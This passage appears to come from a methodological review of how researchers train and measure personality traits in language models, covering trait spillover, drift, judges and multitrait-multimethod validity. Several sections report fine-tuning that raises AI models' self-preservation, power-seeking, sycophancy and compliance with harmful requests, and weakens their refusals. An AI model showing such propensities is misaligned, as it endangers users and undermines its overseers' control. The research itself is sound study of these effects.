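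Two further experiments would have made the result much easier to interpret. Training the encoder on questionnaires alone would show whether questionnaire training can change how the model talks on its own or only strengthens the effect of dialogue training. Giving the TIPI and BFI-2 to the version trained without questionnaires would show whether it had lost the trait altogether or could still report it.

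### No scores for the other four traits

When Cho, Kim and Cheong moved extraversion from 0 to 100, they held the other four targets at 50. Both test inventories measure all five traits, so the same procedure could have shown whether agreeableness or neuroticism moved as well. Neither the paper nor its appendices give those scores, so the discriminant half of the matrix is missing. The dialogues don't supply it either, because the judges compared the speakers on only one trait per conversation. In an earlier prompting study, Cho and Cheong also recorded only the score of the trait they were varying.

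There is some reason to expect spillover. BIG5-CHAT supplied about two thirds of the dialogue examples, and Cho, Kim and Cheong labelled each speaker neutral on the four traits they weren't asked to show. If speakers told to be agreeable also sounded calm, the encoder would have learned to associate sounding calm with high agreeableness and neutral neuroticism.

The questionnaire training tends to have the opposite effect. It used independently drawn targets for each trait, so a high extraversion target was as likely to come with high neuroticism as with low. In Soto and John's two samples of people, the absolute correlations between the five traits averaged .20 and .24, and extraversion correlated at about −.35 with negative emotionality. The models might well separate the traits more sharply than people do on a questionnaire, but less sharply in conversation.

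The profile error sets a loose limit on the spillover. Suppose each trait's score also picks up a share w of another trait's target. With independent random targets, this adds an error of w × 28.9. Given Gemma's total error of 8.9, w can be at most 0.31 if all five traits are equally affected. If only one trait is affected and there is no other error, w could be as high as 0.69, because the total error is averaged over all five traits.

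A model might express only a general impression, an equal mixture of all five target traits, rather than each trait separately. A judge who perceived that impression perfectly would still choose the right speaker in a dialogue about 65% of the time, because each trait is part of the mixture. FATE-5's dialogue accuracy of 73 to 76% is higher, which suggests that its conversations carry more specific information. DPG's 66.7% and prompting's 63.7% on Llama are well above chance, but could come entirely from one general impression.

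The paper also doesn't break down the accuracy by trait. In Cho and Cheong's tests of prompts, neuroticism was consistently the weakest trait, and they suggested that safety training discourages models from expressing anxiety or anger. If FATE-5 has the same weakness, an average of 75% could include a neuroticism score close to chance.

Most of the missing evidence would take little extra work to collect. The models have probably already answered the items for the other four traits, and the judge used in preference training already estimated all five traits from a single reply. If the final judges also rated all five traits for each speaker, their ratings would give a full table of targets against rated traits to compare with the questionnaire table.

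## A 24-trait experiment: what happens to traits that were not targeted

Cho, Kim and Cheong changed one trait at a time and reported no scores for the other four. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, raised one trait at a time and then scored the model on all 24 traits in their set. This produced a 24-by-24 before-and-after matrix for each model and each way of raising a trait. They measured traits only with an LLM judge, so the experiment provides strong evidence about how raising one trait affects the others, but weak evidence about whether different measures agree.

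### Raising one trait at a time

Some of the 24 traits come from personality psychology, such as agreeableness, neuroticism, narcissism and honesty-humility. Others reflect concerns about AI systems, such as seeking power, claiming to be sentient or complying with requests to harm someone. A few are styles of reasoning, such as insisting on the standard procedure even when an exception seems justified. The set contains only two of the Big Five, leaving out extraversion, conscientiousness and openness.

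The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version (before training as an assistant) and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Hunter and colleagues raised traits in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, told the model to show the trait.
- Eight example questions and answers in the prompt showed the trait.
- Supervised fine-tuning trained a LoRA adapter on 50 replies that showed the trait.
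- In reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight replies to each training question, a judge scored them for the trait, and training made the better-scoring replies more probable.

Not every model got every treatment, which left 240 runs. Another 21 fine-tuning runs lowered a trait instead of raising it, for seven traits in each of the three models.

Hunter and colleagues dropped 24 of the 240 runs because the targeted trait had hardly moved. Fine-tuning failed to raise neuroticism in any of the three models, and it raised agreeableness only in the base model. That was the only usable fine-tuning run that raised a Big Five trait. Reinforcement learning raised both traits in every model, so both can be trained. But the fine-tuning results mostly describe other traits, and they may not carry over to Big Five training.

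### From judge scores to one cell

Each trait has its own test of at least 100 questions, 3,683 in all. The judge, GPT-5.6-luna, assesses each reply in two steps. It first rates from 0 to 100 whether the reply gives any evidence about the trait, and replies rated below 50 are excluded. It then rates the trait from 0 to 100, using a written rubric. Without the first step, irrelevant replies would also be scored, and a low score would look like a low level of the trait.

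A question written for one trait can easily measure another. Suppose a cooperation question has two reference answers, one highly cooperative and one not. If the cooperative answer scores 80 on agreeableness and the other scores 30, a change in score on this question could reflect either trait. Hunter and colleagues therefore also scored every reference answer on the other traits' rubrics. They removed questions whose two answers had large score gaps on more than one other trait, had a language model rewrite them, and generated new questions to fill the remaining places.

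The filter allowed questions that overlapped with only one other trait, so closely related pairs of traits may still share content. It may also have removed some overlap that is part of the traits themselves. If cooperative behaviour is partly agreeable behaviour, a test of cooperation without any agreeable content measures something narrower than cooperation as it is usually understood.

The spillover formula starts by stretching the judge's scale near its ends. A score s becomes

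logit(s) = ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

The effect of training on trait A on the score for trait B is then

S(A → B) = (mean logit of B after training − mean logit of B before) / σ_B

The divisor σ_B is the standard deviation of the individual logits for trait B across the untrained model and all versions of it produced in the same way. Setting A = B in the formula gives the change in the target trait.

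Here is one cell with invented scores. A researcher trains a model to be cooperative and tests it for punitiveness on three questions:

| Question | Score before | Logit before | Score after | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −2.15 | 20 | −1.37 |
| 2 | 20 | −1.37 | 40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 30 | −0.84 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 20 | −1.45 | 40 | −0.46 |

The mean logit rises by 1.00 (before rounding). If σ_B is 2.0, the spillover from cooperation to punitiveness is 1.00 / 2.0 = 0.50 standard deviations.

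The logit scale makes change easier to detect in a trait that starts near its ceiling, but it also magnifies the judge's scoring habits there. A rise from 98 to 100 adds 1.63 to the logit, while a rise from 50 to 52 adds only 0.08. The judge's choice between 98 and 100 for an excellent reply therefore affects the logit about twenty times as much as a two-point difference in the middle of the scale.

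### How much the other traits changed

For each successful run, Hunter and colleagues averaged the absolute changes in the untargeted traits and divided by the change in the target. The median ratio over 237 runs was 0.27, so if the target trait moved by two standard deviations, the others typically moved by an average of about half a standard deviation. The ratio ranged from 0.20 to 0.31 across the four ways of raising a trait, the two model families, and raising versus lowering. Runs that moved their target further also tended to move the other traits further (a rank correlation of 0.45).

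In the Dark Triad experiment, the untargeted dark traits rose 88% as much as the targeted ones. The two figures use different units, but most of the contrast probably comes from the choice of traits. The dark traits share a core, while there is little reason to expect a model that insists on procedure to also care about animals.

The ratio of 0.27 depends on more than spillover. It uses absolute values, so random errors in the cells don't cancel out, and even perfectly selective training would produce a ratio above zero. The ratio also includes changes that occur after any training. Dropping the failed runs lowers it, since a run that barely moves its target would have a very high ratio.

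Averaging over the other 23 traits can also hide a large change in one of them. In all but three runs, the target moved more than the average untargeted trait, but Campbell and Fiske's comparison would require it to move more than every untargeted trait. Training models to sound more certain lowered their agreeableness by 2.2 standard deviations, averaged over the three models. If no other untargeted trait had changed, the average change across the 23 would have been 2.2 / 23, or about 0.1 standard deviations.

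### Predicting the spillover

Hunter and colleagues then tried to predict each untargeted cell of the fine-tuning matrices. They scored each kind of prediction by its rank correlation with the observed changes, where 1 means the predicted and observed orders match exactly.

| Basis for predicting how training on A changes B | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on A in the other two models | 0.71 |
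| A system prompt for A in the same model | 0.58 |
| Drift: the average change in B after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning on A in the same model | 0.42 |
| The best forecasts by another language model, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| Neutral fine-tuning | 0.34 |
| Human trait correlations | 0.32 |
| The models' forecasts about themselves | 0.24 |
| The reverse pairing: how training on B changes A | 0.18 |

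The best predictor of how untargeted traits changed was how they changed in other models given the same training, with a correlation of 0.71. This is encouraging because random noise would not repeat across models, but the models shared training examples, test questions and a judge. Drift alone reaches 0.58, so the 0.71 could come largely from changes unrelated to the chosen trait. Correlating the cells across models after subtracting drift would show how much agreement is left.

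Nobody measured the human correlations for all 276 pairs of these traits. Hunter and colleagues gave Claude a summary of published findings, and Claude placed each trait on six broad factors and used them to calculate the missing correlations. Errors in these estimates could therefore make the human correlations predict spillover poorly. For the pairs with the strongest human evidence, the correlation between the human correlations and observed spillover rose from 0.32 to 0.41.

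Hunter and colleagues describe 0.32 as roughly half of the predictable signal, because the models correlate with each other at only about 0.69. Half is the ratio of the two correlations. The ratio of shared variance is closer to a fifth (0.32² / 0.69² ≈ 0.22). Human psychology helps somewhat in predicting spillover, but not enough to be reliable for a particular pair of traits.

Cooperation is the most awkward case. Averaged over the three models, cooperation training lowered agreeableness and caring about the user by 0.52 each, when it should have made the models kinder, since cooperative people tend to be agreeable. It also raised punitiveness by 0.62 and compliance with harmful requests by 0.84. A fairly natural explanation for the increased compliance is that a model that has learned to go along with people may go along with bad requests as well, but this doesn't explain the increased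 punitiveness.

Training models to claim that they are sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10, the largest effect of a benign trait on a malevolent one. Perhaps a model that presents itself as having experiences also presents itself as having something to lose. But benign training raised self-preservation more often than any other concerning trait, so some of this rise may have little to do with sentience.

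Training models on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the predicted 0.60. The prediction was least accurate in the reverse direction, where training on narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. A correlation between two traits is the same in both directions, so human correlations could not predict both results.

After reinforcement learning, the reverse pairing predicted much better, at 0.56. Part of the reason might be that Hunter and colleagues used the same judge for the rewards and the final scores. If two rubrics reward a confident tone, a model trained on either will learn that tone and score higher on both.

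### Drift and how to subtract it

Hunter and colleagues estimated drift in two ways. They averaged the change in each trait over all the fine-tuning runs that targeted something else, and they also fine-tuned three copies of each model on neutral text in the same format. These are three of the estimates for Qwen3.5-9B, in standard deviations:

| Trait | Average after training on other traits | Average after neutral training |
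|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Almost any fine-tuning seems to make this model somewhat less like a carefully trained assistant. Across the 24 traits, its drift correlates at 0.88 with the difference between the base version and the finished one. A general pull towards the middle of the scale could explain part of this, but the correlation is still 0.72 after controlling for the starting scores. Fine-tuning on fifty examples may be enough to undo a little of the assistant training.

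To isolate the effect of a particular target, subtract the drift from the cell:

specific change(A → B) = S(A → B) − average of S(A′ → B) over all other trained traits A′

The average excludes the run trained on A, because that is the run being examined, and the run trained on B, because that training is supposed to change B. The result shows whether training on A changed B more than training on the other traits did on average.

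Cooperation training shows how much difference subtracting the drift can make. The example is only a rough illustration, because the published changes are averages over three models and the drift comes from Qwen3.5-9B alone. Compliance with harmful requests rose by 0.84, and subtracting the drift of 0.56 leaves 0.28. Caring about the user fell by 0.52, but the drift was −0.99, so the specific change is −0.52 + 0.99 = +0.47. Cooperation training then looks mildly good for users compared with the other training, although the trained models scored lower on caring about the user than they did before training.

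Subtracting the neutral results instead leaves +0.69 for compliance and −0.18 for caring, so the choice of baseline can reverse the sign. The average over other traits depends on which traits are in the set, and a set with many unpleasant ones will make compliance with harmful requests look like drift. Neutral text avoids this problem, but it may be less emphatic than text written to display a trait, and so produce too little drift. Reporting results with both baselines is safest. Training each trait downwards as well gives a third estimate without neutral text.

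The target trait needs the same correction. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to care about the user counted as a failure because the score didn't rise by at least 0.2 over the untrained model. But training on other traits lowered that score by about one standard deviation, so keeping it steady would have been a substantial effect, even though the rule would count it as a failure.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a related design. Kaplan fine-tuned models on subtly harmful medical advice and compared them with copies fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions, rather than with the untrained models. Both versions had the same amount of training on the same questions, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the harmful content. For trait training, the equivalent control is a copy fine-tuned on neutral examples with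 the same questions, length and author as the trait examples.

### Three standards for an untargeted trait

There are at least three ways to decide whether an untargeted trait changed too much, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same cell.

The simplest standard is no change at all. Almost any fine-tuning will fail it if the measurement is precise enough, and an imprecise measurement makes it too easy to pass. Kaplan calculated that the smallest change a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. Training Qwen3.5-9B on correct medical advice lowered its refusals from 87.1% to 78.6%, which was too small a change to distinguish from noise. Reporting "no significant change" would be accurate, but it would not rule out a real drop in refusals.

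A claim that a trait stayed the same should come with an equivalence bound, the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval for the change in the trait's score. If the interval runs from −2 to +3 points, the bound is ±3. Readers can then decide whether a change of three points would matter.

The second standard allows the spillover that human correlations predict. If two traits correlate at r in people and training moves the target by d standard deviations, the expected change in the other trait is r × d. Narcissism and honesty-humility correlate at about −.40, so raising narcissism by 2 standard deviations should lower honesty-humility by about 0.8. But, as with the Dark Triad, a correlation across people doesn't show that training one trait will change the other.

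Under the third standard, a procedure passes if untargeted traits change no more than they would from drift. This suits a claim about discriminant validity because it separates the effect of choosing a particular trait from the effect of training at all. But a good procedure can fail when two traits really overlap, and a harmful one can pass. For example, a model that has become much less caring still passes if every other kind of training would have had the same effect.

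After cooperation training, caring about the user fell by 0.52. This change fails the first standard, and it fails the second because human psychology predicts a rise. It is acceptable by the third, at least when compared with Qwen3.5-9B's own drift.

For a multitrait-multimethod analysis, the second and third approaches work best together. The analyst subtracts the drift, then compares the remaining change with r × d, allowing a margin for noise. The total change matters when deciding whether to release a model, because the drift affects users too.

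### One judge and one run per cell

In Campbell and Fiske's terms, each of these matrices uses a single measurement method. The judge's scores can show that two traits moved together, but no questionnaire results or human ratings are available to check whether the judge produced this pattern.

The experiment avoids the most obvious kind of halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of a text affects its ratings of every trait. Each trait has its own questions, so the judge never scores the same reply on two traits. This goes further than the usual advice to judge each criterion separately, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows for the same reason.

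Separate replies don't remove the problem, because a change in style can affect all of them. If fine-tuning makes a model blunter, and the judge marks blunt replies down on agreeableness, caring and honesty-humility, all three scores will fall. The model may really have become less agreeable, but bluntness is no evidence of dishonesty. The size of this effect probably depends on the judge. In essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reported leftover correlations between ratings of different qualities ranging from .15 to .49.

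Hunter and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, rescore 1,200 replies. Its scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.92 overall and at 0.69 to 0.95 for single traits. This agreement makes it unlikely that the scores are peculiar to one model. But the sample is too small to confirm individual spillover effects, with fewer than one reply for every five cells. Both judges also used the same rubrics and may share a bias in how they score blunt replies, and people checked only a few of the scores.

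The same limit applies to the clusters of traits that Hunter and colleagues found. After removing the average spillover for each way of raising a trait, they ran a factor analysis on 19 of the traits and found three groups:

- narcissism, claiming superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy
- agreeableness and caring, opposed to punitiveness and spitefulness
- honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics

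The groups were nearly identical in all three models, and honesty-humility was separate from agreeableness, much as in HEXACO. But one judge scored every model, so if that judge doesn't distinguish agreeableness from caring, the two would be grouped together each time.

In an earlier version of the study with 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, Hunter and colleagues also took a measurement that didn't use the judge's scores: how training shifted the models' internal activity on neutral prompts. All the shifts pointed partly in the same direction, and this shared component made up about half of each one. Once they removed it, the shifts for traits that were opposites in the judged behaviour were no more opposed than those for random pairs. Only one of the six trait clusters in that version reappeared more clearly than expected by chance. This evidence therefore supports drift much better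 than it supports the clusters.

Hunter and colleagues also trained each combination of trait, model and training procedure only once. This matters little for averages over hundreds of cells, but more for the striking examples. The cooperation and sentience effects were positive in all three models, but they are also among the largest of many cells, and picking out the largest values tends to exaggerate them. For example, Kaplan chose a measure for further study after seeing it drop about 18 points in a preliminary test, and found a drop of 12 points with new questions.

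Whether the model reasons before answering may matter even more. Hunter and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan tested the same model with reasoning on and off, after training in which three quarters of the medical advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers to questions about expanding its own resources and influence was 30 percentage points lower, while with reasoning on the difference was about one point. Spillover that is large in Hunter and colleagues' matrices might therefore be hard to see in a model that reasons first, even though the training changed the same weights.

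### Spillover from steering and from imitating people

Activation steering also changes untargeted traits, although it leaves the model's weights unchanged. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) added a direction for one Big Five trait at a time to a model's activations. They increased the steering strength in steps and tracked all five traits in the model's written answers to described situations.

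They then compared the results with a two-factor pattern that psychologists find in people. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. This gives four pairs of traits to test in each of 13 models, and 24 of the 52 cases (46.15%) fitted the pattern. Agreeableness and conscientiousness fitted in ten models and neuroticism and agreeableness in nine, but extraversion and openness fitted in only four, and neuroticism and conscientiousness in one.

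Blas and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a departure from human psychology, but 46% is better than it looks because a case counted only if the two traits moved in the expected relation whichever one was steered, and in whichever direction. Four random signs would all be right only once in 16 tries, though the odds were higher for cases with fewer than four usable results. Steering therefore matches human trait structure about as well as Hunter and colleagues' fine-tuning does, which is better than chance but not well enough to predict any one pair.

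Their measure of "leakage" to other traits, 0.4 to 0.7 for several models, isn't comparable to the ratio of 0.27. It averages the correlations between the steered trait and the others as steering strength increases, so a trait that moves only slightly but steadily gets a correlation of 1.

The broadest shift came from an experiment that targeted no personality trait. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to imitate people's replies to requests for advice, about half of them from Reddit. They had the original model read the new replies and measured its internal activity along directions for seven traits. The replies moved 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite", 2.1 towards "apathetic", 1.6 towards "humorous" and 1.5 towards "evil". The standard deviations are those of the original model's own replies,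 which may vary little in politeness, so the shift could look larger in these units than it would to a reader.

Human raters who didn't know which model had written which reply also judged the imitation models more harmful than the original, by 1.06 to 1.20 points on a seven-point scale, and their tone less fitting. These ratings don't measure impoliteness directly, but they support the same conclusion through a second kind of measurement, which Hunter and colleagues' matrices lack.

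Kumar and colleagues also trained versions of the model on advice the model had written itself, using the human replies only as a guide to the right approach. Those versions, and others trained by reinforcement learning, stayed within about 0.3 standard deviations of the original model on every trait, so the wording of the human replies seems to have caused most of the shift.

Hunter and colleagues found something similar when they trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on untargeted text from three other models. The copies' traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the text, with correlations of .90 for Qwen3-8B, .71 for GPT-4.1 mini and a weak .38 for Nemotron. Apparent drift from fine-tuning can therefore partly reflect the personality of the model that wrote the examples, and a neutral control written by a different model would subtract that model's influence instead.

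## PsychAdapter and Personality Vector: traits judged from generated text

An LLM judge produced every trait score in Hunter and colleagues' matrices. Two other projects used more kinds of text-based rating to evaluate models trained for Big Five traits. Psychologists and a language model rated text from PsychAdapter, and the evaluation of Personality Vector combined a language model's ratings with word counts. The ratings usually followed the target trait. But neither project reports what happened to the other traits, so the ratings may reflect a broader difference between the texts, such as mood.

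### What a rating can mistake for a trait

Human raters read a text and judge its writer's personality. They understand context and jokes, but they are slow and expensive, and two raters can share a stereotype. An LLM judge is much cheaper. Given the text and a description of the trait, it scores the trait or, as in *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025), labels it present or absent. Wright, Ringwald and colleagues tested LLM scoring on human-written text in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*. A trained classifier learns from texts by writers whose traits are already known, so it can pick up anything that distinguishes those writers.

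Word counts involve no judgement, so the same text always gets the same score. The usual program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), calculates what percentage of a text's words belong to categories such as positive tone, friends or certainty. A simple count ignores context, so the "happy" in "I was not happy" counts as a positive word.

All these ratings can confuse a trait with something else:

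- Topic. A text about a party sounds extraverted, even if the writer left early.
- Emotional tone. Cheerful writing can raise ratings of extraversion and agreeableness together and lower neuroticism.
- Length. One positive word is 8% of a 12-word tweet but 0.3% of a 300-word essay, so word counts for short texts are erratic. Longer texts also give a judge more evidence.
- Explicit self-description. A writer who says "I'm very organized" has given the rater the answer, much as on a questionnaire.

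These cues aren't always misleading, since extraverts probably do go to more parties. But a rater who relies on them can't tell an extraverted model from one that has only learned to mention parties.

### How PsychAdapter uses trait scores

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *PsychAdapter*, gave the model five numbers, one for each Big Five trait, in standard deviations from the average. Extraversion is third in their order, so (0, 0, 3, 0, 0) means very high extraversion and average levels of the other four traits.

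At each layer of the network except the last, a trained table of weights W turns the five scores p into a longer vector:

h = p × W

The model treats this vector as the internal state of an extra token at the start of the text, and every later token can attend to it. Each layer has its own table. The calculation is linear, so doubling a score doubles its contribution to the vector. In Gemma-2B, the tables add 55,296 numbers to about two billion weights. Vu and colleagues also trained a LoRA correction, which brought the trained share of the weights to 0.39%.

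The training text was 500,000 tweets and about 681,000 blog posts, cut to roughly their first 30 words. Vu and colleagues had no personality scores for the writers, so they used another model to estimate a score for each message. That model was trained on social media posts by people whose personality scores were available. Its only input was how much a text used each of 2,000 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together on Facebook.

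PsychAdapter therefore learned to write about topics that predict a trait. One of its high-extraversion texts reads "the night is young and the party is just beginning", and a low-extraversion one reads "the computer is back up and running". The difference is easy to see, but an extravert could also have written the second text.

### What the psychologists rated

To test a trait, Vu and colleagues set it to −3, 0 or +3, left the other four at 0 and generated five texts at each level. Two psychologists with doctorates sorted the three groups into low, neutral and high without knowing the settings. They did this ten times for each trait.

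The psychologists were right 87.3% of the time on average, and 91.0% when every text began with "I like to", compared with 33.3% for guessing. They beat chance on all five traits. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.67 without the opening words and 0.85 with them. The opening steers the text towards hobbies, which makes rating easier but brings the text closer to self-description.

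The levels were far apart. If a trait is normally distributed, only about one person in 740 scores more than three standard deviations above average. Vu and colleagues also tested five levels, from −3 to +3 in steps of 1.5, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge and ten texts per level. Without the opening words, accuracy for Gemma-2B was 98.7% with three levels and 73.0% with five. For Llama-3-8B, it was 97.3% and 67.6%. Guessing among five levels would give 20%. So PsychAdapter can express intermediate levels, but less reliably than the expert ratings suggest.

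On the texts that the psychologists rated, Claude matched the intended level slightly more often than they did (93.5% against 89.2%, averaged over texts with and without the opening). It agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that Claude can replace experts on this task, though the agreement would be just as high if Claude and the psychologists all judged by topic. One apparent reason Claude sometimes disagreed with both psychologists is that it overlooked a preference for solitary activities as a sign of introversion.

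Vu and colleagues report no ratings of the four traits they held at average, so discriminant validity is unclear. The published samples suggest a problem, because a rater could sort many of them by cheerfulness alone. A high-extraversion text expresses excitement about a trip to New York, a high-agreeableness text about the weekend, and a text for high life satisfaction about a wedding. A much more informative test would mix texts from all five traits and ask the psychologists which trait the researchers had changed.

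The closest test of this kind combined a mental health score (depression or life satisfaction) with age. Two experts identified all four combinations of high and low without error. But age was easy to infer from topic, since the text generated for younger ages mentioned parents and school, while the text for older ages mentioned spouses and children.

Vu and colleagues also converted combinations of warmth and dominance into extraversion and agreeableness, generated text for them, and judged that the results fitted psychological theory. They give examples but no ratings. Their printed conversion assigns high agreeableness and low extraversion to a dominant person of average warmth, which is backwards. This may be a misprint, but it is a good reason to want blind ratings.

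Holding the topic fixed would remove one of the alternative explanations. The preprint *PsychAdapter* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives examples in which the model completes a sentence about "the upcoming test". At low neuroticism the test "is going to be a breeze", and at high neuroticism it "is making me sick". The event is the same in both, so the difference is in the reaction. However, the psychologists rated only unprompted text and the "I like to" texts, not these completions.

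Vu and colleagues evaluated PsychAdapter only with ratings of its generated text. The later *FATE-5* comparison also used questionnaires to test a rebuilt PsychAdapter, so it is the better source on whether text ratings and questionnaires agree.

### Personality Vector: adding and scaling weight changes

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, fine-tuned a model for each trait and then combined the results by arithmetic. They trained ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIG5-CHAT, one for the high and one for the low level of each trait. Let θ stand for all of a model's weights. The personality vector for a trait level p is the change that training made:

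φ_p = θ_p − θ_base

Adding some multiple α of this vector to the original weights gives a new model:

θ′ = θ_base + α × φ_p

Suppose training moved one weight from 0.200 to 0.206. Setting α to 0.5 gives 0.203, setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned value of 0.206, and setting it to 2 gives 0.212, twice the change made by training. Sun and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 2.0 and found correlations above .9 between α and the score for the target trait. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

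Those scores came from an interview based on the BFI. For each item, the model answered a question such as "Are you outgoing, sociable?" in its own words, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 on the trait. Ten people rated a sample of 400 answers, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at .92 on average.

The advantage of this format is that the model doesn't have to choose a digit or match its answer to the right end of the scale. But the rating is not independent of the questionnaire. When a model playing Beethoven received the high-extraversion vector, it answered the question about being outgoing by calling itself "a true extrovert". GPT-4o only had to turn that statement into a number. Its agreement with human raters is evidence that it did so accurately, but a model that had only learned to describe itself as extraverted would get the same high score.

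Whether a text rating is independent of a questionnaire depends first on the prompt for the text, then on the rater's instructions. An answer to a BFI item is still self-report, whoever scores it, unlike a reply to a customer who wants a refund. In *Stories of Your Life as Others*, the scorer filled in a questionnaire about each life story, so the two measures shared items. Training can also connect the measures, as in *FATE-5*, where the same encoder learned from questionnaire answers and dialogue. Ratings of PsychAdapter's unprompted posts are independent in all three respects.

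### Word counts that mix opposite signs

For their other measure, which used no questionnaire items, Sun and colleagues asked each model to introduce itself in 300 words and ran the text through LIWC. For each trait they chose five word categories, rescaled each category so that its lowest observed value was 0 and its highest was 1, and averaged the five.

For agreeableness, the categories were negative emotion, friends, politeness, positive tone and social words. All five count positively, so negative emotion raises the agreeableness score. If a model's text becomes hostile, and negative emotion rises by 0.5 while positive tone falls by 0.5, the two changes cancel out in the score.

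Some traits also share categories. Extraversion and neuroticism have two of their five in common, tentative words and words of certainty. If the categories were uncorrelated and varied equally, this overlap alone would make the two scores correlate at 2/5, or .40. In people the two traits are negatively correlated, so a discriminant test using these word counts would have a built-in error.

### What happens when five vectors are combined

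To set all five traits at once, Sun and colleagues added five vectors to the same model. They tried all 32 combinations of high and low at each of four values of α from 0.1 to 0.4, which gave 128 models. The table gives the correlation between each trait's setting and its measured score. DaRE randomly removes part of each vector (half here) and scales up the rest, so that the vectors interfere less.

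| Trait | BFI interview, plain sum | BFI interview, with DaRE | Word counts, plain sum | Word counts, with DaRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .55 | .55 | .16 | .34 |
| Conscientiousness | .69 | .77 | .20 | .38 |
| Extraversion | .69 | .71 | .26 | .32 |
| Agreeableness | .53 | .64 | .20 | .31 |
| Neuroticism | .42 | .56 | .08 | .17 |
| Average | .58 | .65 | .18 | .30 |

In the interviews, every trait followed its setting less closely when combined with other traits than when trained alone. Neuroticism's match to its setting fell the most when the vectors were simply added together. DaRE improved the match for every trait except openness.

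Sun and colleagues attribute the drop from above .9 to .58 to interference between vectors. But they also cut the largest α from 2.0 to 0.4, because models became worse at following instructions when the five α values added up to more than 2. A narrower range of α lowers correlations even without interference. If the scores respond linearly with constant noise, a correlation of .9 would fall to about .4 if it was calculated across high and low vectors together, or about .7 if it was calculated separately for each. The improvement with DaRE is better evidence of interference because the range of α was the same with and without it.

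There is also a good geometric reason to expect trouble from merging. Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above .3 across the ten vectors, where 0 would mean unrelated directions. If five vectors of length 1 have a similarity of exactly .3 between each pair, the part they share makes up 30% of each vector's squared length. When the vectors are added, the shared parts line up and contribute 25 × .3 = 7.5 to the squared length of the sum, while the rest contributes 5 × .7 = 3.5, so the shared part rises to 68% of the total. Merging therefore amplifies whatever the vectors share, which may be a conversational style rather than a trait.

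The subtraction experiment supports the same conclusion. Subtracting the low-agreeableness vector should make a model more agreeable, but the score fell from 4.24 to 3.60. Subtracting the high-agreeableness vector lowered it to 2.60. The target effect is 0.50, and the drift is −1.14. Sun and colleagues write that subtracting low-trait vectors raised the scores, but in their table it lowered all five. For every trait, the drift is larger than the target effect. They noticed that the altered models often said that, as an AI, they had no feelings, and such an answer can get a low rating on any trait.

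The two measures agree only loosely from trait to trait. Both respond most to conscientiousness when DaRE is used, and the word counts respond least to neuroticism. Sun and colleagues don't report the correlation between the interview and the word counts, which is the convergent validity used in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. If the two measures have nothing in common except the setting, their correlation is the product of the two values in the table. With DaRE, this product is .77 × .38 = .29 for conscientiousness and .09 for neuroticism. Other shared influences could make the actual correlations much higher or lower.

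The two measures disagree more clearly for prompting. On Llama, prompts with trait adjectives produced an average correlation of .83 in the interviews and .29 in the word counts. Prompts with a full description of each trait raised the interview correlation to .89 but lowered the word-count correlation to .19. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, but on GPT-4o both correlations rose. A fuller description probably gives the model more to say when asked about its personality, without making its general writing more distinctive.

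Each of the 128 models has settings and interview scores for all five traits, but Sun and colleagues report only how each setting correlates with the score for its own trait. They could also have tabulated spillover by correlating each setting with the scores for the other four traits.

In one quite different test, Sun and colleagues added personality vectors to a model that can interpret images and showed it photographs that Flickr users with high or low trait scores had liked. Ten people judged whether the high-trait or the low-trait version responded more favourably. Sun and colleagues report that each version tended to respond more favourably to images matching its trait level. Including images liked by low scorers is a sensible control, because a high-trait version that had simply become more positive would respond favourably to those too.

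### Personality-tuned social agents

Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, applied the ratings to conversations aimed at solving a practical problem. They took the traits from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or choices: extraversion or introversion, sensing or intuition, thinking or feeling, and judging or perceiving.

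Psychologists have criticized the MBTI's reliability and validity, and personality researchers often prefer the Big Five. Krabbe and Shi acknowledge this and chose the MBTI because binary labels are easier to evaluate. But with binary labels, as in the essay experiment, small differences near the cut-off produce opposite results, so a disagreement about a type can come from the labels rather than the model.

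Krabbe and Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct on about 582,000 examples. Most were forum posts by people with a known MBTI type, and the rest were everyday dialogues labelled by a classifier trained on those posts. If the classifier used topic to assign type, the models learned the same association.

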